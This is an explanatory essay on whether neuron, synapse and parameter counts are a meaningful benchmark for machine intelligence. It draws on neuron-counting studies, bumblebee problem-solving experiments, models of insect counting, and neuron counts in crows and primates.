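# Is the size of a brain a useful benchmark for machine intelligence?

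## What is counted when a machine is compared with a brain

Researchers, journalists and forecasters often judge computers by comparing a quantity that describes a brain, such as its number of neurons (nerve cells), with an apparent counterpart in the machine. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, an essay on what artificial intelligence means for mathematicians, makes the usual comparison. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. The largest artificial networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, the numerical values set during training, which people often liken to synapses. On these figures, the brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest networks have parameters.

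Other comparisons in the same essay give different results. If parameters are compared with neurons instead of synapses, the machine is level with the brain or ahead of it by up to about twelve to one. Developers train large models on some 10¹³ words or word fragments, while a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, so the machine leads by at least 10,000 to one. Training also draws megawatts for months, while the brain uses 20 watts. So we can't say whether a machine is "as big as a brain" without specifying what is being counted. Whether the answer tells us anything about ability depends on what the two numbers represent.

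### Neurons, synapses and their counterparts in a computer

A neuron receives signals from other cells, mostly on a tree of fine branches, and sends its own signal down a long fibre. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. At the end of the fibre, the spike reaches a synapse. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases molecules that cross a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres and make the receiving cell more or less likely to produce a spike. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, the two cells' membranes can be as little as 2 or 3 nanometres apart, and ions pass directly between the cells through channels, as *Gap junctions* describes. The strength of a synapse can change, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes.

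An artificial neuron is a line of arithmetic. It takes some input numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the parameters. A training procedure called gradient descent sets them. It calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the network's error on its examples, makes all the changes at once, and repeats this many times. A weight is like a synapse in that a large positive w lets one input raise the output strongly, much as a strong synapse lets one neuron drive another. There is little other resemblance to biology. The output is an ordinary number, and in most networks nothing corresponds to a spike.

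Suppose a layer of 1,000 artificial neurons takes 1,000 inputs. It has a million weights and a thousand constants, or about a million parameters. One pass through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or about two million FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). At a hundred passes a second, the computer performs about 200 million FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The parameter count stays the same however fast the machine runs, so it is naturally compared with the brain's number of synapses, while FLOP/s has to be compared with the rate at which the brain computes. Nobody can measure that rate directly, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the brain's figure alone is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

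All of these counts add up things that differ from one another.

| Count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Neurons | Cell type and size, connections per cell, the wiring, the body |
| Synapses | Which cells they join, how strong each one is, changes through learning, signals that bypass synapses |
| Spikes or operations per second | Their timing, what they compute, what the system has stored |
| Parameters | The network's design, its training data, how often it uses each parameter |
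| FLOP/s | The program, the memory, whether the system learns |

A count of neurons leaves out a lot. A single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the human cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. That is more than the whole nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* contains, so "one neuron" is hardly a fixed unit. Cells also differ in kind. The fruit fly connectome (a map of its neurons and the synapses between them) that Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* came with labels for more than 8,400 cell types. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports that strong connections were largely stable from one fly brain to another, but that connection weights in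 general were surprisingly variable, both within and between animals.

Insects also seem to get more from each neuron. In *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, Stolte (2021) reports neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg's explanation that a small insect may have one or a few neurons for a function where a vertebrate has thousands or tens of thousands, and that the larger number gives the vertebrate more precision.

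Wiring maps fill in part of what the totals omit, but they are not enough to explain behaviour. Biologists have worked from the worm's wiring for decades, yet Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome*, writes that the circuits behind its behaviour are still incompletely described and the functions of many neurons are unknown. Emmons also finds that the muscles of the body wall feed signals back into the network, so the relevant system includes more than neurons. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* maps a separate network that operates outside the synapses through monoamines, a family of signalling chemicals that includes dopamine and serotonin.

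### Counts for five animals

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 6,400 to 20,600 chemical, plus gap junctions |
| Fruit fly, brain | about 139,000 to 199,000 | about 130 million |
| Honeybee, brain | about 810,000 to 960,000 | about 1 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | – |
| Human, brain | about 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| – of which cortex | about 16 billion | – |
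| – of which cerebellum | about 69 billion | – |

The ranges come mostly from differences in method. For very small nervous systems, researchers photograph thin slices of the tissue with an electron microscope and trace every cell. For larger ones, they dissolve the brain to free the cell nuclei, stain those that belong to neurons, and estimate the total from a sample. The two methods give different counts for the fruit fly. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced 139,255 neurons, while Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, got 199,380 from dissolved tissue. For honeybees, *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 neurons in workers, some 430,000 of them in the parts that process vision, and *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* gives 960,000 for the species.

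The worm *C. elegans* is agreed to have 302 neurons, but counts of its synapses differ. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a reconstruction with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, while *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* uses one with 20,589 chemical synapses. If counts of chemical synapses differ threefold for the best-mapped nervous system, a human total given to the nearest power of ten is about as precise as anyone could expect.

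The human figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reconstructed the individual counts (78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion) and asked how precisely a sample of four can estimate the average. The usual 95% confidence interval is the sample mean plus or minus t·s/√n. With a mean of 86.1 billion, a standard deviation s of 8.1 billion, n = 4 and t = 3.182, the margin is about 13 billion, so the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gives 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges do not overlap, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference.

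As statistics this is a fair complaint. For comparisons with machines it matters little, because the whole span from 61 to 99 billion is less than a factor of two. The choice of brain region matters more. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that people usually associate with thought, makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons. The cerebellum, a compact structure at the back that does much of the work of coordinating movement, has 10% of the mass and about 80% of the neurons. All the rest of the brain has only about 690 million, according to Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*. A machine with 20 billion artificial neurons would thus be past the human cortex and not a quarter of the way to the human brain. (The cortical figure is itself soft: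 *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.)

Weight is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor proxy for any of these numbers. Stolte notes that the brain of the sea hare, a giant sea slug, is much larger than an entire fruit fly but has only 18,000 neurons. Among mammals, Herculano-Houzel compares the capybara, a large rodent whose 75-gram brain has 1.6 billion neurons, with the capuchin monkey, whose 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion. They differ because rodent neurons get bigger as they get more numerous. Brain mass grows roughly as N^1.55 across rodent species, where N is the number of neurons, and as N^1.06 across primates. A brain with ten times the neurons is therefore about 35 times heavier in a rodent and 11 times heavier in a primate.

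### Necessity and sufficiency

In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel explains why a count might be expected to track ability. Neurons are the units that compute, so a brain with more of them should be able to compute more. If brain size stands in for neuron number, this argument ranks elephants and several whales above people, which she takes as a reason to drop size and keep neurons. Counting synapses instead would not obviously help. The little evidence she cites suggests that synapse density is about the same in different species, in which case the total simply follows brain size and elephants again rank above people. That constancy can hold among mammals at most, since Dorkenwald and colleagues find 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre in the fly, compared with less than one in mammalian cortex.

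Applied to machines, the reasoning supports two separate claims, and both rely on two terms that need fixed meanings. A machine has "brain-scale parity" if it matches a brain on some stated count, and "general capability" if it is competent across many unrelated tasks, including new ones.

Necessity is the claim that no machine below the brain's count can have general capability. Sufficiency is the claim that any machine that reaches the count will have it. Neither claim implies the other. For example, someone who thinks a machine needs both 10¹⁴ parameters and the right training accepts necessity but denies sufficiency.

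Each claim is universal, so one good counterexample defeats it. A machine that falls well short of the count but still copes with many unrelated tasks, some of them new to it, would refute the claim of necessity. A machine that reaches the count but cannot cope with such tasks would refute the claim of sufficiency, and a network of 10¹⁵ parameters with random values would be one, which shows how strong that claim is when taken literally. Its defenders presumably mean a machine with a sensible design and adequate training, in which case the claim depends largely on what counts as sensible and adequate.

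Evidence from animals cannot refute a claim about machines, but it can undermine the reason for believing that claim by showing that ability does not reliably track the count in brains, which are the source of the benchmark.

Whether a counterexample succeeds depends on which count the claim uses. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, so it seems to count against sufficiency if the claim is about neurons in the whole brain. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, so the elephant is not a counterexample to a claim that was about cortical neurons from the start. Switching to cortical neurons only after hearing about the elephant is harder to defend, because a claim whose count changes after every counterexample can never be refuted.

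The choice of tasks matters in the same way. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but this is not evidence against the claim that general capability requires the scale of a brain, because chess is only one task. A fairy wasp with fewer than 10,000 neurons can fly, walk, mate, find a host and lay its eggs there. Whether this varied set of tasks comes close to general capability depends on how much weight one gives to tasks the wasp's ancestors never faced. Language models raise the opposite difficulty, since they can do a wide range of tasks in text but a much narrower range of tasks that need a body.

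### Proof, forecast and gauge

Some people use the brain only to show what is possible. A human brain is a physical object with general capability, so its number of neurons and synapses can be enough when they are suitably arranged. This argument does not assume that so many parts are necessary, or that every arrangement of them would work. It also does not help anyone find a working arrangement, which evolution and a childhood supplied in the brain's case. Applying the argument to computers requires an estimate of how much computing does the work of one synapse. The argument still holds if that estimate is too high, because hardware that more than matches the brain would still be enough, but it fails if the estimate is too low.

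Forecasters estimate the brain's count, extend the trend in hardware until machines reach it, and take that date as their forecast for capable machines. Such machines may arrive earlier if the claim that the brain's count is necessary is false, and the date may pass without them if the claim that it is sufficient is false. A forecast can tolerate exceptions to both claims as long as the count is roughly right on average, so a single counterexample weakens the forecast less than it weakens the claims. Interpreting the count is the harder problem. Shiller (2026) faces it in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which estimates how many AI systems with traits such as agency and personality will exist by 2050. Earlier estimates used numbers of basic operations. Shiller points out that this requires some sense of what different numbers of operations mean, and mainly counts individual systems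 by the roles they fill.

The most demanding use of the count is to estimate the ability of a system that already exists, for example by reasoning that a model with one per cent as many parameters as the brain has synapses must be one per cent as capable. This works only if ability rises in proportion to the count, even across systems as different as a brain and a data centre. Herculano-Houzel argues for neuron counts as a guide to differences between species, but she does not assume that ability is proportional to them. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, but she does not infer a threefold advantage in either case. She expects ability to grow faster than the number of neurons, perhaps with thresholds. She also rejects applying the pattern to individual people, and cites a study that found no significant correlation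 between brain size and general cognitive ability within families. Researchers can more simply test an existing machine on the tasks themselves, so a count is useful mainly for machines that nobody has built yet.

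## Bumblebees: complex behaviour from about a million neurons

A bumblebee has about a million neurons, one for every 86,000 in a human brain, yet bumblebees have learned or worked out several tasks that psychologists once thought only large-brained animals could manage. They are a poor fit for the pattern people often have in mind when they expect a capable machine to need as many parts as a brain, which is that humans have large brains and do things that small-brained animals apparently cannot.

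### A ball, a flower and a low ceiling

More than a century ago, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees and left boxes lying around. The chimpanzees stacked the boxes and climbed up to the fruit. Psychologists call it insight when an animal solves such a problem without training, copying or trial and error. On 4 June 2026, *Science* published a study by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues at Finnish universities that gave bumblebees a version of the problem.

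The bees had a blue ring with sugar solution in the middle, which the researchers call a flower, in place of the banana, and a Styrofoam ball in place of the boxes. Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* describes a round arena about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, too low for a bee to fly in but too high for it to touch the ceiling from the floor. The bees first met the flower on the floor with the ball nearby, and learned that blue meant sugar and that the ball was harmless. Then the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees pushed it off to drink. For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits that could hold the ball. A bee was meant to roll the ball into the pit under the flower and climb onto it.

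Each bee had one trial of up to 15 minutes, and about 75% of the fully prepared bees succeeded. Two comparison groups took the same test. One knew the flower but had never encountered the ball, and the other had encountered neither. Prisco reports that these bees could not solve the puzzle. The preparation evidently mattered, but this comparison does not show why. A bee that has never seen a ball may simply be afraid of it, and Loukola says that one purpose of the training was to remove that fear.

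The bees had less to work out than the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* suggests. In it, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". But the team's open data and methods, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), list a stage of pre-training in which bees displaced the ball to get at the reward. The bees had therefore already got sugar by moving this ball, but they still had to work out how to use it, because nobody had taught them to bring it to a flower or to stand on it.

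Bumblebees also like rolling balls. A bee might push the ball around in play, or because pushing it had brought a reward before, until the ball happened to drop into the pit under the flower. Or the bee might steer the ball towards any blue it could see. In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems*, Loukola accepts that the bees could have passed the first test by chance while playing. The team therefore ran further experiments with barriers.

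| Experiment | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the ball under the flower on the ceiling and climb onto it | Bees with less preparation |
| 2a | Do so with one barrier between the ball's starting place and the flower | Moves towards the flower's side and moves away from it |
| 2b | Move the ball past several barriers into the final compartment | Bees in an arena without a flower |
| 3 | Move the ball into one of two compartments, with the flower's place out of sight from the start | The wrong compartment |

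The researchers placed the ball under red light, which bees cannot see. According to NPR, about 80% of a new group of bees got the ball under the flower when barriers blocked the view. A bee that only steered towards visible blue should have failed.

The most precise figure in the press reports is 16 successes among 22 bees, but the reports do not agree on where it belongs. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* gives it for a test in which a wall hid the flower. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* gives it for the basic task with pits in the floor. The difference matters because the chance of success by luck depends on the task. If these 22 bees had the two-compartment choice of experiment 3, a bee with no idea where the flower was would be right half the time. The probability of 16 or more successes would then be

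[C(22,16) + C(22,17) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 110,056 / 4,194,304 ≈ 2.6%

where C(22,16) is the number of ways to pick 16 bees out of 22. If one also counts equally lopsided results in the wrong direction, the probability doubles to 5.2%, just outside the 5% that many biologists use as a cut-off. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 50% to 89%. So the count would be only modest evidence if it stood alone.

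If the count comes from the arena with four pits, and each bee made one random roll, then 16 or more successes would occur only three or four times in a million. But this understates the odds of succeeding by chance, since a bee could make more than one roll in its 15 minutes. The comparison groups are more useful than either calculation, because they had the same arena and the same amount of time to succeed by chance.

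Lars Chittka, a bee researcher at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved in the study, compares the hidden-flower task to seeing that a lightbulb needs changing and fetching a ladder from another room. The comparison may overstate the result. A bee could inspect the compartments before it touched the ball, and the team recorded the number of inspections and whether the last one was on the flower's side. To succeed, a bee might need only to look, walk back and remember the side while pushing the ball a few centimetres. That requires memory and a goal, but not picturing the whole solution in advance. Eva Ringler, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Bern, says in SRF's *Unterschätzte Insekten* that whether the bees really planned ahead needs closer study.

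A simpler account of insight is that the animal combines skills it learned separately. In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues showed that pigeons could solve Köhler's problem after separate training in pushing a box towards a target and in climbing on a box to peck at a toy banana. Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, built a touchscreen test on the same principle. Their pigeons learned separately to steer a figure around barriers and to send it through portals, and then faced puzzles in new configurations. The bumblebee result fits this account fairly well, with ball-pushing and the attraction to blue as the separate skills. Even so, the bees had to combine the skills in the right order, and most did so in a single session.

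### Strings, balls and puzzle boxes

The ceiling experiment followed a decade of experiments in which bumblebees handled objects. According to Scientific American, researchers taught bumblebees to pull a string for a reward in 2016, and untrained bees then learned to do it from trained ones. *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), an earlier study by Loukola and colleagues, used a ball. Bees that had learned that a ball could produce a reward rolled it themselves when they had the chance. As the title indicates, they improved on the behaviour they had watched, which is harder to explain as simple imitation.

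Researchers used a puzzle box to track how a habit spread through a bumblebee colony. Either of two coloured tabs could open the box, and demonstrator bees learned to push one of them. Scientific American's *Bumblebees Show Off Their Own Puzzle-Solving Culture* reports that some bees began to copy the demonstrators within a day, while others took up to four days. Bees occasionally discovered the other tab, but they always went back to the one their colony's demonstrators used. In two control colonies without demonstrators, some bees also worked out how to open the box, though most did it only a handful of times. A harder version in 2024 required two steps, the first of which brought no reward. Bees learned the sequence from trained demonstrators, but none discovered it alone.

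A lone bee can learn to open the one-step box, and the presence of other bees mainly makes it quicker and more persistent. A bee has to learn the solution to the two-step box from another bee, and researchers had to train the first demonstrators. Social learning therefore lets bees do things they could not discover alone, as it does in people, and a neuron count for one animal leaves this contribution out.

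### Counting with four neurons

Impressive behaviour does not always need much neural circuitry. Counting is the best-studied example, because researchers have tested it in honeybees and modelled how the bees might do it.

*Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) describes the first evidence of counting in bees, from the mid-1990s. Chittka and Geiger set up a row of yellow tents, each 3.5 metres high and 75 metres from the next, and trained honeybees to fly 262.5 metres to a feeder between the third and fourth tents. Then they moved the tents closer together, so that the old distance fell between the fourth and fifth. Most bees (76%) still flew the old distance, but about a quarter landed after the third tent, as if they had been counting. Across all variations of the experiment, between 8% and 26% of bees went by the number of tents. Later experiments in a flight tunnel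 used stripes with varied spacing, so the bees could not rely on distance. The bees learned to stop after a set number of stripes, up to four, and continued to do so when discs or baffles replaced the stripes.

Honeybees have also learned to prefer the card with fewer shapes, and to treat a blank card as the lowest number. Some researchers concluded that the bees have concepts of "less than" and "zero". Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, asked how small a circuit could produce the same choices.

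The proposed explanation starts with how a bee flies. A bee inspects a pattern from 1 to 2 centimetres away, passing over the items one by one. At that distance, a nerve cell with a 60-degree field of view covers a patch only 1.2 to 2.3 centimetres wide, so it takes in only part of the pattern at a time. A display of four dots becomes a sequence of dark and light, and the bee can count the flickers without having to take in the whole display at once.

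The first of the four artificial neurons responds whenever the brightness changes. It feeds two memory neurons, each of which also feeds back into itself and so holds on to a slowly fading trace. In outline, each memory value m is updated as

m ← d·m + w·b

where b is the signal from the brightness neuron, w is the strength of the connection, and d is a number slightly below 1 that makes the memory fade. One memory neuron has a strong connection, so a single change in brightness drives it close to its maximum. The other has a weak connection and rises a little with each change, which makes it a rough counter. The fourth neuron subtracts the counter from the first memory. Its output therefore falls as the number of items rises.

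To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first memory stays at 1 and each change in brightness adds 0.03 to the counter. Flying over an item produces two changes, one at each edge, so the output is 1 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.88 after two items, 0.82 after three and 0.76 after four. A bee that has learned to choose two items rather than four can leave if the output drops below about 0.8 and land if the scan ends first. When Vasas and Chittka gave their simulated network what a real bee would have seen along its recorded flight path, this rule reproduced that bee's landings and departures. Reversing the rule makes the bee prefer larger numbers. The network never compares two cards, and nothing in it represents "two", "more" or "zero".

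With idealised flight paths, the network also matched the results of the "less than" experiment. It chose more accurately as the numbers grew further apart, as the bees did, and it ranked the blank card lowest. It outdid the bees, which failed to choose zero over two. Using the flight path meant the network needed far fewer units than an earlier model of number sense, which took in all the items at once and needed 480 units plus 50 for input.

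The figure of four neurons, however, leaves out the cells of the eye and visual system that feed the brightness neuron, and everything that keeps the bee on the right path at the right height. The bee must also avoid counting an item twice, and Vasas and Chittka write that how it keeps track is not fully understood. They set the connection strengths themselves, without asking how a bee would acquire them, and did not test the circuit on a wide range of other inputs. They expect a real bee to use more than four neurons, perhaps tens, because living cells are noisy, but that would still be a tiny fraction of the bee's roughly one million neurons.

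Experiments could test the model. If it is right, the bees' counting should be colour-blind. A delay mid-scan should make a bee underestimate, because the counter fades, and forcing the bee to look from further away should make it less accurate. A bee should also be unable to learn to choose the middle of three numbers, since a single threshold can pick out only the high end or the low end. Later evidence supports the general idea of counting in sequence. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* (Eckert, Bohn and Spaethe, 2021) cites experiments in which honeybees went through the items one at a time even when there were only a few, all visible at once.

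Eckert and colleagues also cite a model with a single spiking neuron that did about as well as honeybees on a task of this kind. Their own experiment found only a modest number sense in stingless bees, a group that includes many species smaller than honeybees. They trained 49 bees to expect sugar at cards with either one or four shapes. In the test, the bees chose the right number 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the right number appeared in the wrong colour, or with the wrong total area, their choices no longer differed from chance.

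### The smallest insects, and what larger brains add

Some animals, such as the fairy wasp, have far fewer neurons than a bee. Wasps of the genus *Megaphragma* and beetles of the genus *Scydosella* are about the size of an amoeba, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, and one wasp species has only 215 brain neurons with a nucleus. That count excludes neurons without a nucleus, so we can't conclude from it that the wasp has a smaller nervous system than the roundworm, which has 302 neurons.

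Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, consider why large brains exist if small ones can do so much. They point out that many insects have varied movements, elaborate societies and some of the abilities that psychologists call cognitive. They argue that researchers have to understand the circuits to explain these abilities, because the size of a brain region is a poor guide to what it does. Part of their answer about large brains is that large animals need larger neurons, which alone makes their brains bigger. As *Arthropod spatial cognition* explains, large animals also need more neurons to serve their larger sense organs and muscles before they have any to spare for other purposes.

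Chittka and Niven add that large brains contain more copies of the same circuits, which allow finer senses, more detailed perception, more parallel processing and more memory storage. They think these advantages are unlikely to produce the new kinds of behaviour that people tend to associate with big brains. They suspect that how a brain is divided into modules, and how those modules are connected, matters more.

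The list of advantages seems more convincing than the conclusion drawn from it. An animal or machine with general capability must hold many unrelated skills and a great deal of knowledge, so more storage and more parallel processing could be what it needs. A difference in quantity can also become a difference in kind. For example, an animal that can hold ten steps in mind can make plans that an animal limited to two cannot.

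Experiments on bumblebees hint at such limits. McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026), in *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, gave bees artificial flowers in unfamiliar shapes and tested some of the bees in a cluttered arena. Those bees took longer to find the new flowers and were less likely to land on them. The researchers suggest that a complex environment may use up cognitive resources. But clutter could also slow down an animal with a larger brain, so the result does not show that the bees had too few neurons.

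### Complex behaviour and general capability

Loukola concluded from the ceiling experiment that "the number of neurons is not correlating with cognitive abilities," as he told Scientific American. One species cannot establish that, because a correlation is a pattern across many species and can survive a few that do better than their neuron counts predict. But the bees, with about a million neurons, do refute the simpler claim that complex behaviour requires a large brain, if rolling a ball to an out-of-sight place and using it as a step counts as complex.

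Whether general capability needs a large brain is a separate question, because a single animal or machine would have to combine all the skills. The bumblebee experiments cover a fair range of tasks, involving strings, balls, puzzle boxes and unfamiliar flowers, but different bees performed them, usually after preparation for the specific task. Nearly all the tasks also have a sugar reward. Even *Arthropod spatial cognition*, which fully recognises bees' abilities, compares honeybees with the less able fish and reptiles and places them well below primates and crows. The bee's repertoire is narrow compared with that of a human, who may learn to cook, drive, read contracts and comfort a child.

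The counting models weaken the evidence from bees in another way. Four neurons can reproduce choices that looked like a grasp of zero, which suggests that people are poor judges of how difficult a task is. Vasas and Chittka make this point, and advise against rating a task by how hard it would be to solve with human-style symbols. But a feat that needs so few neurons is weak evidence of what a million can do. Other experiments may have the same problem. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* lists a study in which bumblebees learned a rule about the relation between stimuli, but after long training switched to a simpler policy of repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing one that had not. Researchers who counted only correct choices might not have noticed the switch.

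Nobody has yet explained the ceiling experiment with a four-neuron network, and there is reason to doubt that anyone will. The counting network works because a bee's flight turns the task into a stream of flickers, and there is no obvious equivalent for rolling a ball to a place the bee can't see. The burden is therefore on the sceptic to show one, and Chittka and Niven's advice to study circuits applies to both sides.

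Another objection is that much of the bee's wiring is inherited, the product of a very long history of natural selection. A bumblebee worker lives for weeks, too short a time to learn to see, walk, fly and forage from nothing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that much of what animals do depends on wiring laid down by their genes, and that learning within a lifetime adds less than machine-learning researchers tend to assume. Since a genome is too small to specify each connection in a large brain, it must contain compact rules for growing them.

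A bee's genome is far too small to list every connection in its brain. Specifying which of a million neurons a synapse connects to takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so a full list for a billion synapses would take 20 billion bits. The genome has roughly 250 million letters at two bits each, or 500 million bits, a fortieth of that total. Any wiring a bee inherits must therefore be encoded in highly compressed form, and the hard part was finding rules that compress it so well.

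Bumblebees seem to benefit from this preparation when they visit flowers with five nectaries, the small wells that hold nectar. Skorupski and colleagues report that wild bumblebees usually probe five and leave, and very rarely try a sixth. In the laboratory, bumblebees needed more than 1,000 trials to learn to leave an artificial flower after two or three probes. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so inherited wiring may not fully explain the contrast. Still, it shows how much a small brain's apparent ability can depend on whether the species already faces the task.

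This objection gives a reason to doubt that engineers could easily build something as able as a bee from a million artificial neurons. They would have to find the wiring, and a neuron count doesn't indicate how hard that would be. But the objection doesn't show that a large number of parts is necessary, because a network that performs a task with few neurons is small wherever its wiring came from.

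Researchers who see real flexibility in bees offer two replies. Loukola says that the team chose a task without a natural counterpart, since bees do not need to roll objects to feed, and that the young workers had never experienced anything like it. This rules out the idea that the full solution was instinctive, though bees' fondness for rolling balls may have given them part of the skill. Bhambore adds that a few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there, which the paper does not report. The experimenters had to record these bees as failures, although the bees had found an unintended solution. This is an anecdote about very few animals, but a fixed routine for pushing balls would not produce such behaviour.

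Wild bumblebees have also shown some flexibility without long training. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* describes experiments by Martin-Ordas in which a bee saw two objects, one dipped in sugar solution, and then had to find the object in the matching position in a second pair. The bees chose by position within the pair, even when the objects in the second pair looked different and matching by appearance would have led them to the wrong one.

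Another reply is that the deflationary explanation may be no simpler than the one it replaces. After a simulated predator attack, bees respond more cautiously to an ambiguous signal. Some researchers interpret this as a state like pessimism, and others as a change in motivation. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* argues that motivation is itself a mental state, so both explanations appeal to mental states. The objection is fair, but it would not apply to an explanation as explicit as Vasas and Chittka's circuit.

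There is good evidence that bumblebees behave flexibly and do more than react by reflex. To test for general capability, experimenters would have to train the same few bees on string, ball, puzzle-box and counting tasks in turn, and check whether they kept the old skills as they learned new ones. If the bees could not retain more than three skills, that would support Chittka and Niven's view that larger brains provide more storage. If they retained all four, that would weaken the case that general capability requires a large brain.

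## Crows, elephants and people: where neuron counts predict ability

Neuron counts predict ability better among vertebrates than among insects, at least when researchers count the neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds. Apes, monkeys, crows and parrots all have a great many pallial neurons, and they do well on many of the same laboratory problems. Much of the evidence comes from Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators, who have used the same counting method on more than 200 vertebrate species.

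### Counting the nuclei in a dissolved brain

In the older method, stereology, a researcher counts the neurons inside small frames placed at random on slices of brain, then scales up the count to estimate the total. The estimate is accurate only if the sample is representative, which is hard to achieve in the cortex because the density of neurons varies from one part to another.

Herculano-Houzel's method, the isotropic fractionator, removes this unevenness before counting. As *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* explains, a detergent dissolves the tissue but leaves the cell nuclei intact, and shaking spreads them evenly through the liquid. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei glow under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scaling up to the whole volume gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to NeuN,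 a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, then shows what share of the cells were neurons.

Suppose a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei. That is a million per millilitre, so 40 millilitres of the liquid contain nuclei from 40 million cells. If 30% of the nuclei carry the neuronal protein NeuN, the tissue had 12 million neurons. A few types of neuron lack NeuN, but they are too rare to affect the totals much.

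### Crows and parrots

Olkowicz and colleagues applied the method to birds in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016), Herculano-Houzel, a senior author of the study, explains that so many fit because most of a bird's neurons stay small and connect to their neighbours, and only a few grow large enough to reach distant regions.

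Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* calculates from the same data that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum. The ratio is 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives maximum counts of 3.14 billion neurons for parrots and 2.17 billion for songbirds. These are totals for the whole brain, although Lewis assigns them to the pallium. The pallium has about 1.9 billion of these neurons in the blue-and-yellow macaw and 1.2 billion in the raven, and both counts are within the range found in monkeys.

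| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | about 14 g | about 1.2 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 21 g | about 1.9 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,600 g | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |

These counts may help explain why some birds with small brains do well on tests of self-control. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species on such tests. In one of them, the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. The species with the largest brains did best, but few of the 36 were birds. Other researchers later tested three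 members of the crow family and reported the results in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains*. They suggested that neuron numbers might explain the result better than brain size. According to the commentary *Bird brains*, the counts by Olkowicz and colleagues then supported this suggestion.

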